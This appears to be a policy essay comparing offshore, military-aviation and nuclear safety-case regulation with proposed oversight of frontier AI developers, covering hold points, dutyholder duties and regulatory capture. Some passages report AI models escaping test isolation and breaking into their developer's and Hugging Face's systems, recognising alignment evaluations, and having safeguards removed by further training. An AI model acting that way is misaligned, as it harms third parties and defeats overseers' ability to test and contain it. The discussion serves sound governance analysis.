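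Verification adds a check by someone other than the company's operating staff or the regulator. The company lists the equipment whose failure could cause a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one, such as fire pumps and shutdown valves. An independent and competent person then examines whether this equipment is suitable and stays in good repair. The company chooses and pays the verifier, who must not judge their own work or answer to the managers responsible for the equipment. Verification replaced a system in which approved bodies certified that installations met set standards. On Piper Alpha, a competent verifier might have discovered the blocked spray nozzles, which Occidental had long known about but had not finished fixing.

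### The rest of the package

The safety case was one of several reforms. Before Cullen reported, the government had already required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines, a prescriptive measure that dealt directly with the risers. Regulations on the management of installations and on fire, explosion and emergency response followed in 1995, and regulations on the design of installations and wells followed in 1996. Hansard (1996) records four new sets of offshore safety regulations since Cullen's report, including the safety case regulations. Barrell (1992), who headed the HSE's offshore division, described a reappraisal of the organisations and the legislation.

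The newer regulations mostly set goals. Those on wells, for example, require the company to prevent any unplanned escape of fluids so far as is reasonably practicable. The newer regulations also affect what goes into the safety case, because a company has to show in it that it can meet its other legal duties. The offshore precedent therefore includes the new valves, the companion regulations and the new regulator as well as the safety case. A law that only required AI developers to write safety cases would copy a small part of it.

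### Why real regimes are mixed

Researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 offshore companies for the HSE's 1995 evaluation. When asked about possible drawbacks of the new regime, the managers' most common worry was a return to detailed, prescriptive rules. Most of those who raised it were thinking of the fire and explosion regulations and their approved code of practice, rather than the safety case regulations.

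An approved code describes one acceptable way to meet a legal duty. A company may choose another, but if the HSE prosecutes it for breaching the duty, the company has to satisfy the court that its method complied, so following the code is usually safer. The Robens committee had intended something like this. It recommended that inspectors and tribunals take approved codes into account so that voluntary standards would carry weight. It also praised regulations that accepted a tractor cab only if it met the relevant British Standard, which made a voluntary standard compulsory in practice.

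Relevant good practice, the established standards and methods that a regulator expects companies to meet or exceed, can harden into rules in a similar way. Once inspectors know and trust a method, a company that prefers another has to spend time and money proving that its alternative is as good. Most companies will therefore adopt the familiar method, even though Parliament never required it. This lets small operators rely on what others have learned and inspectors compare like with like, but it also brings back some of the rigidity that goal-setting law was supposed to remove.

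In *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, Thompson and Taylor (2018), safety consultants who want to keep the offshore regime, argue that it has drifted too far from Cullen's purpose towards ticking boxes. By their count, the safety case regulations grew from 17 in 1992 to 41 in 2015, and the schedules, which spell out what a safety case must contain, grew from 8 to 14. A safety case can now be 800 to 1,000 pages long. Because it has to address the companion regulations, it may cover room temperatures and washbasins as well as explosions. They suggest a shorter version for the people who work on the installation. Their evidence is professional experience rather than a survey, but the growth of the regulations is easy to verify.

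The nuclear industry has a similar complaint. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), written for a government taskforce, reports that nuclear law and regulators put process before outcomes. The taskforce recommends returning the safety case to its "original purpose" as a document for the company's own use, instead of a paper exercise to win approval. Its main task was to make nuclear projects faster and cheaper without reducing safety, and it acknowledges that the industry has an excellent safety record, so the review is evidence about burden and delay more than about danger. It still suggests that a regime built largely on goals can become as procedural as one built on rules.

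The offshore regime has always combined fixed rules with flexible goals, which is relevant to the dispute between Clymer, Feakins and their colleagues over hard standards for AI safety cases. A law on AI could likewise fix some requirements, such as how soon a developer must report a serious incident, and leave the developer to argue that its safeguards suit a particular model. Regulators would find it difficult to decide when a method for testing models is established enough to become the expected one. If they decided too early, developers might keep using a test after models had learned to recognise it.

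### Rules and safety cases compared

Buhl and colleagues describe the advantages and disadvantages of safety cases compared with specific rules, and conclude that neither is better in every industry. Cullen's findings are relevant to only some of their points.

| Point | Comparison by Buhl and colleagues | Bearing of Cullen's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Good rules are hard to specify, and they go out of date | Support: the offshore rules lagged behind technology |
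| Innovation | Rules give companies no incentive to do more than they require | Support: rules and guidance discouraged alternatives |
| Responsibility | Rules leave the choice of measures to regulators, who know less than companies | Partial support: the operator knew more, but ignored warnings |
| Transparency | Outsiders can scrutinise public rules more easily than long, technical safety cases | No direct evidence |
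| Consistency | Checking rules is more objective; judging a safety case takes discretion | No direct evidence |
| Cost to the company | Rules are often cheaper to comply with, unless they are badly written | No direct evidence |
| Gaming | Rules have loopholes; a weak safety case may pass a subjective review | Some support for both concerns: Occidental had procedures on paper but did not follow them |
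| Undue influence by industry | Companies may find it easier to lobby over rules; reviewing safety cases leaves more room for favours | No support for either: Cullen found no evidence that the department put production first |
| Cost to the regulator | Rules are cheaper to check but may cost more to write and update | Some support: Cullen wanted a specialist inspectorate with adequate resources |

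The evidence is strongest for the criticisms of rules. Cullen examined an industry that worked under detailed regulations, so he had evidence of their faults. No British offshore installation had yet operated under a compulsory safety case, so the inquiry could not show that safety cases would avoid those faults or what new ones they might create. Thompson and Taylor's 800-page documents, from nearly thirty years later, are better evidence on transparency, and they support the case for rules.

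The entry on responsibility matters most for AI. Like an AI developer, Occidental knew its own system far better than the regulator, and it had reports describing the kind of fire that destroyed the platform. Its managers did not act on those reports, and the department's inspectors were too few and too poorly guided to make them do so. Letting an AI developer choose its own safety measures would carry the same risk unless the regulator had staff who could recognise a neglected warning and the authority to demand an answer.

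## Dutyholder responsibility: whoever creates the risk must show that it is controlled

A law that lets a company choose its own safety measures makes sense only if the company has to answer for its choice. This is the principle of dutyholder responsibility, which people often shorten to "whoever creates the risk must show that it is controlled". The slogan combines three claims that a law can adopt separately: the dutyholder is legally responsible for the risk, writes the safety argument, and bears the burden of proof.

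Most British employers are legally responsible for the risks of their work but do not have to write a safety case. A nuclear operator must also write one and is legally responsible for its adequacy, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022). The Ministry of Defence was responsible for the safety of the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, but a contractor wrote most of the safety case.

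### The burden of proof

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Where an activity needs a regulator's permission, the operator carries that burden before the activity starts. EDF had to show that the Hunterston reactor was safe before restarting it, so ONR could keep it shut without proving that it was dangerous.

British law also places a burden on the dutyholder in criminal trials. Under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, anyone charged with failing to do something so far as is reasonably practicable must prove that it was not reasonably practicable "to do more than was in fact done". According to Liability Risk and Insurance's case note *Defence of reasonable practicability*, the prosecution must first prove only that the state of affairs at work created a risk of injury, and need not identify a specific breach. In most criminal trials,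 by contrast, the prosecution has to prove every part of the offence.

In February 1975 an MP asked the government to move this burden back to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused. He replied that defendants would already have considered which precautions were practicable, because the Act required them to (Hansard (1975)). Lawyers later disagreed about how heavy the burden was. CMS's *Health and safety prosecutions*, a law firm's briefing, describes a Crown Court ruling that the accused had only to produce enough evidence to raise the issue. In December 2002 the Court of Appeal held in Davies v Health and Safety Executive that the accused has to prove the defence, but only on the balance of probabilities. That decision appears to have settled the conflict, according to CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*.

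An AI developer would find section 40's burden of proof harder to meet than a factory owner does. Once prosecutors had shown that a model exposed people to a risk, the developer would have to prove that no further test or safeguard was reasonable, in a field with few agreed standards to cite. Its safety case would probably be its best evidence. But the safety case would also record every hazard the company had noticed and left unresolved, so its lawyers might want to keep such hazards out of it. A regulator that wanted candid safety cases would have to consider this before copying section 40.

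### Why the operator writes the argument

Making the operator write the safety case has a practical purpose as well as a legal one. Lord Cullen saw it as how an operator "demonstrates to itself" that its activities are safe, as quoted in the UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*. To write one, engineers have to list what could go wrong, work out what would prevent it, and check that the equipment they rely on exists and works. The people who run the plant learn its weaknesses if they take part.

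Operators can then use the safety case to run the plant. A nuclear safety case should set the operating limits, the maintenance and inspection schedules, and the staffing and training that safety depends on. The Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors to check that they can trace each requirement from the document to the plant. It also expects the owner of the safety case to be a manager who is directly responsible for the facility and understands the argument. At Hunterston, for example, a limit on cracked bricks that EDF had written into its own safety case kept its reactor shut. Fingleton's complaint that nuclear safety cases have turned into documents for the regulator suggests that operators do not always use them to run their plants.

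### The Nimrod safety case

RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, was lost over Afghanistan in 2006 after catching fire shortly after refuelling in the air. Fuel had probably overflowed from a valve, run back along the fuselage and seeped into a compartment containing a hot-air duct, which ignited it. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave traced the danger to design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The Military Aviation Authority notes that quite possibly no part of the aircraft failed. The design itself was hazardous, and the main purpose of a safety case is to find such hazards.

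The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's own Nimrod team carried out the last. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

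BAE Systems, the ministry's team and QinetiQ all did their work badly, according to the review's executive summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard from the hot duct. At handover meetings in 2004 it deliberately hid from the ministry how much was unfinished and gave the impression that the job was done. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the company's reports carefully. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated the duct "tolerable".

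In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised.

The Military Aviation Authority lists several errors that anyone with access to the aircraft or its records could have found:

| Claim in the safety case | The aircraft in service |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
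| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing from some parts and was in poor condition in others |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

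In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, helped draw up the safety case and that very few people there knew it existed. Maintenance staff could have corrected the figure for leaks, and aircrew could have explained when the duct was hot.

The people who wrote and checked the safety case assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. This record showed only that such a fire was uncommon. Some of it also dated from before the aircraft had aged and before BAE Systems' predecessor fitted permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. A hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, during work on the safety case, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". An AI developer might make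 the same mistake by citing the uneventful release of earlier models as evidence that a new one is safe, especially if the new model has abilities that the earlier ones lacked.

### Haddon-Cave's remedies and the limits of the example

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases, and in 2017 he still called them "invaluable". He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk, and he wanted front-line operators and maintainers to have a major role in writing them. He proposed the name "risk case" because "safety case" encouraged writers to assume safety and then argue for it.

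His main remedy was to stop contractors from writing these documents. In the 2017 speech he described the Nimrod safety case as "entirely outsourced", but according to his own review, the ministry's team did the final phase. That team also rated the duct "tolerable". Bringing the work in-house would have helped only if the staff had consulted the crews and examined the evidence, which they could have done regardless of who wrote the document.

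He also wanted the military regulator to own each aircraft's risk case and write it with the armed services. In the civil model, by contrast, the operator owns the case and the regulator judges it. A regulator that owns the case has less reason to look for its faults. The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, according to a later speech (Judiciary of England and Wales, *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*). They led to a new military aviation authority, which ministers described to MPs in December 2009 (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*). The authority's current manual nevertheless places the responsibility on the operator. Its audits have found that people in defence still have a poor understanding of what a robust safety case requires, especially when buying new aircraft.

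The Nimrod had no independent statutory regulator in 2006. The ministry operated the aircraft, commissioned the safety case and approved it. The disaster is therefore evidence about safety cases as a method, but it cannot show whether a civil regulator would have caught the errors.

Some of the same faults occur in civil industries. At the public inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, a senior railway inspector called the use of consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective". The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has found safety cases that did not match the actual state of the plant, sometimes because their writers did not know it well, and others that deferred unsolved problems to some future plan. ONR knows about these faults because its inspectors, unlike QinetiQ, read the documents.

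### Who the dutyholder would be for AI

A reactor normally has one operator, which knows the plant, controls its use and can shut it down. Similarly, a company that trains an AI model and offers it only through its own app is the obvious dutyholder, because it knows how it trained the model, can monitor its use and can withdraw it.

Responsibility is less clear when another company builds a product on the model. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that much of the hazard analysis then falls to that company. Someone must also verify that the system meets its safety requirements. This is difficult even for the developer, because engineers lack a detailed understanding of how a trained model works, and the product company usually knows less about the model than the developer does.

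In commercial aviation, the aircraft manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each make a safety argument for their own part of the work. The Military Aviation Authority thinks this works because airlines operate in a clearly defined, stable and well-understood setting. It requires a single safety case for each military aircraft because military flying varies much more. General-purpose AI also involves many companies, but its uses are at least as varied as those of military aircraft. A hospital and a robot maker might build on the same model, and each might assume that the developer had dealt with a hazard that the developer had left to its customers.

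A law could make both an AI developer and the customers who build products on its model dutyholders. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 does something similar for workplace equipment, giving duties to designers, manufacturers and suppliers as well as the employer. The developer might have to tell its customers what it had tested and which uses it could not support, and each customer would then write a safety case for its own product. The regulator would have to check that the developer's and the customer's arguments were consistent.

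Responsibility is even harder to assign for downloadable models. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy and remove its safeguards by further training. That person creates the immediate risk but may be anonymous and unable to write a safety case, so a duty on users alone would be very difficult to enforce. The developer is easy to find but cannot monitor or recall the copies, so any duty on it would have to take effect before publication, and its safety case would have to cover the changes that users were likely to make.

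### What the developer learns and who checks its argument

A company learns most from a safety case while it can still change the design. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, warned in 2008 about the "apologetic safety case", which engineers write once the design is final. As the Military Aviation Authority explains, a company that discovers a serious fault this late must pay for a redesign, restrict how people use the system, or find an argument that the fault does not matter.

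A developer that starts its safety case after training can still learn enough to add monitoring, limit access or cancel the release. But it can no longer choose different training data or a design whose reasoning is easier to inspect, two of the early decisions that Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to cover. Late work can still be valuable. BAE Systems began the Nimrod safety case more than 30 years after the aircraft entered service, and Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent one would have prevented the loss. An AI developer can also adjust a finished model with further training, which is much easier than rebuilding an aircraft, and apply what it learns to its next model.

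A company that expects to profit from a model has an interest in concluding that it is safe. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases tended to give the answer the customer or designer wanted. The Office for Nuclear Regulation warns of a "good news culture" in which expert judgement nearly always favours the plant. Bloomfield and Rushby see a technical version of this problem in AI companies' safety frameworks, which try to reduce risk by adjusting the model itself, and compare it to "the fox guarding the henhouse". In other critical systems, engineers who cannot fully trust a component often add a separate one, called a guard, to check its behaviour as it runs.

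The usual answer to this conflict of interest is to require someone outside the company to review the safety case. QinetiQ had that role for the Nimrod, but it never clarified what the role involved and sent an inadequately briefed employee to the most important meeting. Kelly adds that criticising a safety case takes different skills from writing one, and that organisations often overlook the skills needed for criticism. An outside reviewer of an AI safety case would need those skills, the freedom to run its own tests, and access to the staff who trained the model. It would also need the full list of unresolved hazards, which BAE Systems withheld from its customer in the Nimrod case.

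## Nuclear site licences, hold points and continuing dialogue with the regulator

A British nuclear site licence requires the operator to give the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) any safety document it asks for. The licence also lets ONR stop work at chosen points and shut a plant down. Proposals to examine AI models at several stages of their development are more like this licence than like a single safety case.

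### The licence and its conditions

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, a reactor needs a licence that names one company, one site and the installations allowed there. The licence has no expiry date, but a company that buys the site must apply for its own. ONR must attach whatever conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety, and may change or revoke a condition at any time.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)'s *Licence condition handbook* (2017) sets out the 36 standard conditions. A few impose a direct duty, such as condition 27, which forbids a company to run a plant unless its safety devices are connected and in good working order. Most of the others require the company to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for some part of its work, such as training staff. ONR can require its approval for any part of these arrangements, and the company may not then change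 that part without new approval.

An "arrangement" is in effect a procedure that the company writes for itself. Condition 22, on modifications, requires the company to have a procedure for sorting proposed changes to a reactor by their importance to safety and justifying them in writing. It does not list which changes are safe. Inspectors can check whether the procedure is good enough and whether staff follow it. A similar condition for AI might require a developer to have a procedure for deciding which changes to a model need fresh tests, without naming the tests.

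| Condition | What the company must do | What ONR can do |
|---|---|---|
| 14, safety documentation | Produce and assess safety cases for every phase from design to decommissioning | Demand copies |
| 15, periodic review | Review and reassess its safety cases systematically | Direct it to review chosen matters by a set date |
| 19, construction | Control the building of new plant, in stages where appropriate | Forbid the next stage without consent; halt the work |
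| 21, commissioning | Test new plant, record the results and complete a safety case before operating | Forbid operation without consent |
| 22, modification | Sort changes and experiments by their importance to safety, and justify them | Forbid the next stage without consent; halt the work |
| 23, operating rules | Derive operating limits from the safety case and keep to them | Require approval of chosen limits |
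| 31, shutdown | Shut down any plant or process when ONR directs | Decide when it may restart |
| 36, organisational capability | Keep enough money and staff for safe operation, and control reorganisations that may affect safety | Halt a reorganisation |

Condition 36 applies to the company rather than the plant. A similar condition for AI developers could cover a decision to disband a safety team or move its staff to product work.

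Condition 13 requires a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including someone independent of the company's operations. The company must send ONR a full record of each meeting within 14 days. If it intends to reject the committee's advice, it must tell ONR and give its reasons. ONR therefore learns about disagreements inside the company while they are still going on. At AI companies, outsiders may hear of such disagreements only when a former employee describes them, as Robinson did after leaving OpenAI.

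### How ONR gives and withholds permission

The conditions give ONR six formal instruments, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) calls primary powers:

- A specification names the matters that ONR wants to control, such as the stages of construction that need its permission.
- A consent allows the company to go ahead with a controlled activity.
- A direction orders the company to do something, such as shut down a plant.
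- An approval fixes a procedure or an operating limit, so that the company cannot change it alone.
- An agreement relaxes a requirement, for instance by letting the company postpone an inspection.
- A notification gives formal notice, for instance that the company must submit its safety case before operating.

ONR combines these instruments to create a hold point, a stage in a project that work may not pass without recorded permission. ONR specifies the stage, the company submits a justification for continuing, and ONR issues or withholds a consent. A company that continues without consent commits an offence, because the 1965 Act makes it a crime to breach a licence condition (HSE, *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions*). ONR can also revise or withdraw a consent later.

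For much of its work, ONR prefers a less formal method. A company can commit in its own arrangements to wait for ONR at certain points, which gives ONR what it calls derived powers. ONR usually releases this kind of hold point with a letter of agreement, where "agreement" has a different sense from the one above. For less important matters, an email or meeting minutes may be enough. Inspectors choose the method according to the hazard, the novelty and complexity of the work, the safety margins, how much depends on people acting correctly, and the company's record.

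Derived powers have no basis in statute, but they work because ONR can use its primary powers if a company ignores them. A voluntary agreement between an AI developer and a government tester looks much like a derived power, except that the tester has no primary power to fall back on.

### One reactor project, stage by stage

A power station reactor design that is new to Britain will probably go first through generic design assessment, in which ONR and the environmental regulators examine it before they consider it for a particular site. The designer submits a safety case based on an assumed range of site conditions. The full assessment has three increasingly detailed steps, and a design that passes receives a Design Acceptance Confirmation, which is generally valid for ten years.

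ONR can refuse this confirmation, but granting it does not allow anyone to build. The assessment is voluntary. A company may instead have its design examined during licensing, at greater commercial risk, but ONR will not accept a company into licensing unless a design review is complete or under way.

The company then applies for its site licence. It submits evidence that the site is suitable and that the company can run a nuclear plant, including details of its staff, its management and the people who control design decisions. It must also be an "intelligent customer", able to specify its contractors' work, supervise it and judge the result. ONR may ask for a period of shadow working, in which the company follows its new procedures as if the licence were already in force. If ONR refuses the licence, the company has no statutory right of appeal, but it can ask ONR to review how it reached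 the decision, seek judicial review, or correct the faults and apply again.

The next hold point usually comes before the first structural concrete is poured for buildings that matter to nuclear safety. The company submits a pre-construction safety report on the design at that particular site, and ONR can refuse to let construction begin. ONR steps in before there is nuclear fuel on site, and so before there is any radiological danger, because construction limits the options for changing the design. A company that discovers a design fault after laying the foundations may argue that the remedy has become too expensive to be reasonable, so the hold point forces companies to consider remedies while they are still cheap.

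Once the plant is built, the company tests it in stages. ONR can forbid the first delivery of nuclear fuel to the new installation without its consent. The company typically submits a pre-commissioning safety report and later a pre-operational safety report. By this time the safety case has to cover the plant as built, including changes made during construction, and anything the tests revealed. Another hold point usually comes before first criticality, when the reactor first sustains a chain reaction. ONR can refuse to let the reactor start even after the company has paid to build it.

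Permissioning continues while the reactor operates. ONR may require its consent for a restart after a maintenance shutdown, or for an important modification. The ten-yearly review of the safety case under condition 15 is not a hold point, so the reactor does not have to stop when the review is due. If ONR finds the review inadequate, it can direct the company to do more work, and if it doubts that the plant is safe, it can order a shutdown under condition 31.

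### Inspectors, specialists and fees

ONR has more than 600 staff, while Britain has fewer than 40 licensed nuclear sites. It charges about 95% of its costs to the companies it regulates. Not all the staff are inspectors, and ONR also regulates nuclear security and the transport of radioactive material. Even so, its staffing contrasts sharply with that of the Department of Energy, which had only a few offshore inspectors in 1988.

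*The economic impact of ONR safety regulation* (Radov, Spackman and Koenig, 2016) reports that each site deals with a dedicated ONR team, which brings in specialists from groups that work across all of ONR's programmes. The site team knows the plant and its managers, while a specialist in, say, graphite or fault analysis can compare the company's argument with other companies' submissions.

When a company plans work that may need permission, the lead inspector meets its staff to learn what they propose, what could go wrong and what evidence they are preparing. The inspector then decides whether a hold point is necessary and which specialists to involve. ONR typically advises companies to allow three months for a decision. Before issuing a formal permission, inspectors write a report justifying it, which another inspector checks.

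ONR's permissioning guide also limits this contact. Inspectors may warn a company early that it is departing from good practice or closing off a safer option. They should normally receive the formal safety case only after the company's own final committee has approved it. If they accept a draft to save time, they should give no formal feedback on it. The guide warns that contact too early or too often can distract the company, weaken ONR's independence, and lead the company to believe ONR has accepted an immature proposal.

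ONR calls its general approach "enabling regulation", which means working constructively with companies to solve agreed safety problems. World Nuclear News' *UK explains 'enabling regulation' approach* reports that this is easiest where a company already complies with the law. Radov and colleagues found that companies in most of ONR's programmes described good professional relationships with senior inspectors. At Sellafield, the country's largest nuclear site, they said that reforms since 2014, including a relationship of trust and respect, had made a major contribution to productivity.

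ONR commissioned that study, and much of it rests on interviews with inspectors and the companies they regulate. The economists did not assess ONR's technical judgements. Their findings are good evidence that regular dialogue can be workable and efficient, but much weaker evidence that it prevents accidents.

### The same stages for an AI model

An AI regulator could set hold points before training, internal use and release, and after a major modification. The developer would submit a fuller safety case at each one, as a nuclear company does.

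| AI stage | Nearest nuclear stage | What the developer could submit | What the regulator could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | First structural concrete | The planned size of the run, the abilities it may produce, security measures, and points at which training will pause for tests | The start of the run |
| Before internal use | Fuel delivery and commissioning | Early test results, limits on what the model can reach, and plans for monitoring it | Use by the company's own staff and automated agents |
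| Before release | First criticality | A safety case for the intended users and uses, with results from outside testers | Release, or release without further safeguards |
| After a major modification | Condition 22 | What has changed, how important the change is, and which tests the developer has repeated | The modified version |

A hold point before training would let a regulator review choices that are hard to reverse, such as the training data. But the regulator would have much weaker evidence at this stage than it has for a reactor. Engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave before building it, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities by testing it after training. The regulator would therefore need further hold points during training.

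OpenAI has proposed something similar for its own work. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is a phase of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

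The comparison with concrete also understates the danger of training and testing. Unlike concrete poured before the fuel arrives, an AI model can take harmful actions while its developer is still testing it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes this happening during internal cybersecurity evaluations, in which models ran with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Without being instructed to, they also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

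A hold point before release would have come too late to prevent this, as would one before internal deployment if the law did not count a safety test as deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate precautions for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The research precautions rely on containing models in isolated environments. A regulator that followed the nuclear model would want to examine that containment before a test of dangerous abilities began, just as ONR can require a safety case before fuel arrives.

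Pressure for earlier examination is growing in the United States. In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), also asked for mandatory, independent audits.

### Voluntary tests, self-imposed pauses and proposed examiners

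The UK AI Security Institute already tests some models before release, but only with the developer's cooperation. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Early access gave the institute important information about the model and a reason to doubt what such tests show.

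*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that even the best outside assessments of frontier AI lack features that are standard in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. It recommends that audits cover the whole organisation, including internal deployment and how the company makes safety decisions. Condition 36 and the nuclear safety committee give ONR a comparable view of its licensees.

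Some developers also pause work voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest phase of training. Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

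These pauses come at roughly the same stages as nuclear hold points, one before the main work begins and the other before an important internal use. They can help, because staff may use the time to find a fault. But a nuclear hold point lasts until the regulator accepts the company's evidence, while the 14-day wait ends on a known date and Anthropic decides what to do with anything it learns in the meantime. Anthropic can also shorten or abandon the wait, for instance if a competitor moves ahead.

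An unsigned American proposal from November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, calls for dedicated federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, citing the oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards as the models are built. Their work would be limited to national security and would exclude content moderation and business decisions.

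This proposal adopts the use of inspectors but omits much of the British licence. Government agencies would write a scale of AI hazards and set the safeguards for each level, so the proposal relies more on prescriptive rules than on the developer's argument that its system is safe. It includes no hold points for commercial models and no stated power for examiners to stop a training run, so they might see a danger early and still have to persuade the company to act.

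Two bills from the following weeks come closer to permissioning, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment, and would let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which Hashim says would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

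### Weeks against years

ONR usually takes three months to make one decision, which would be a long time in AI, where developers can change a model within weeks. By the end of a slow review, the regulator might be assessing a version that nobody still intended to use. A review every ten years would be too infrequent to be useful.

Nuclear regulation offers several ways to reduce this problem. Under condition 22 a company sorts its modifications by importance, and ONR needs to examine only some of them. An AI regulator could likewise approve a developer's sorting procedure, let the developer handle routine updates alone, and reserve hold points for changes such as a large new training run or access to new tools. This depends on the developer knowing which changes matter. Reactor engineers can often trace how altering a component will affect the plant, but AI developers are less able to trace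 the effects of changing a model. A small amount of further training can remove a model's safeguards, so some dangerous changes would probably be classed as routine.

A safety case can also cover a range of versions. In generic design assessment, the regulator accepts a reactor design for any site within stated limits, and a site outside them needs more analysis. Buhl and colleagues' imaginary AI safety case similarly allows for later improvement. The developer would still have to measure that improvement reliably, which might be difficult if the model can recognise tests.

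Regulators can do much of their review before the formal request. ARI illustrates this with a fictional developer called Unicorn, which notifies the government 45 days before it intends to use a new model internally. By then the resident examiners have known about the model for months. A separate team from a national laboratory then tests the model. ONR's early meetings with companies also allow review to start before the formal request, although its staff have decades of experience with reactors.

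Supporters of hold points can also reply that slowing a developer down is sometimes the purpose, as with the long shutdown at Hunterston. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that a leading developer can tolerate a modest wait, at least when it chooses the timing. A compulsory wait would be harder to defend if it applied to one country's developers but not to their foreign competitors. The difference in speed is therefore a good reason not to copy ONR's timetable, but a weaker objection to hold points themselves, provided the regulator can get useful evidence in the time it has.

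### Dialogue and capture

A regulator that works closely with a company may come to share its outlook and protect its interests, a problem known as regulatory capture. Inspectors depend on the company for information, and they may find it awkward to reject a proposal they have advised on. Governments can add to the pressure. Radov and colleagues were told that a British scheme for assessing the cost of regulation to business was designed to make regulators see the companies they regulate as customers.

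The risk could be greater in AI because a few very rich companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models. An examiner who hopes to work for one of these companies has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Examiners based permanently at one developer would also see less of how others handle the same problem.

The most prominent recent criticism of British nuclear regulators is that they are too strict. Fingleton says they frequently make overly conservative and costly decisions, in a system that punishes failure but cannot reward success. This criticism is some evidence against regulatory capture, although the brief given to Fingleton's taskforce gave it reason to notice excessive caution. The taskforce also found that nuclear companies, many of them near-monopolies, have little financial incentive to challenge disproportionate decisions. AI developers face strong competition,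 so they would probably contest a delay much harder.

One remedy is to separate the people who talk to a company from those who judge its safety case. In ARI's scenario, the resident examiners do not carry out the formal evaluation. The visiting specialists each cover one kind of risk across all developers, so they can notice when one company's safeguards fall behind. ONR gets some of the same protection from combining site teams with shared specialists, and from its rule against giving formal feedback on draft safety cases.

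ONR recovers its licensing costs under statute. A nuclear company cannot stop paying because it dislikes a decision, or hire a more lenient regulator. This gives ONR some protection against capture, which matters because it takes most of its income from the companies it regulates. An AI developer that chooses its own auditor can stop paying it or hire a more lenient one. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, so the terms on which developers can dismiss them will be very important.

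Under a voluntary arrangement, a tester who publishes an unwelcome result may lose access to the next model, so even one with no close ties to the company has a reason to be lenient. ONR's inspectors can safely be on good terms with a company partly because the licence guarantees their access if relations break down.

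## Reasonably practicable risk reduction and gross disproportion

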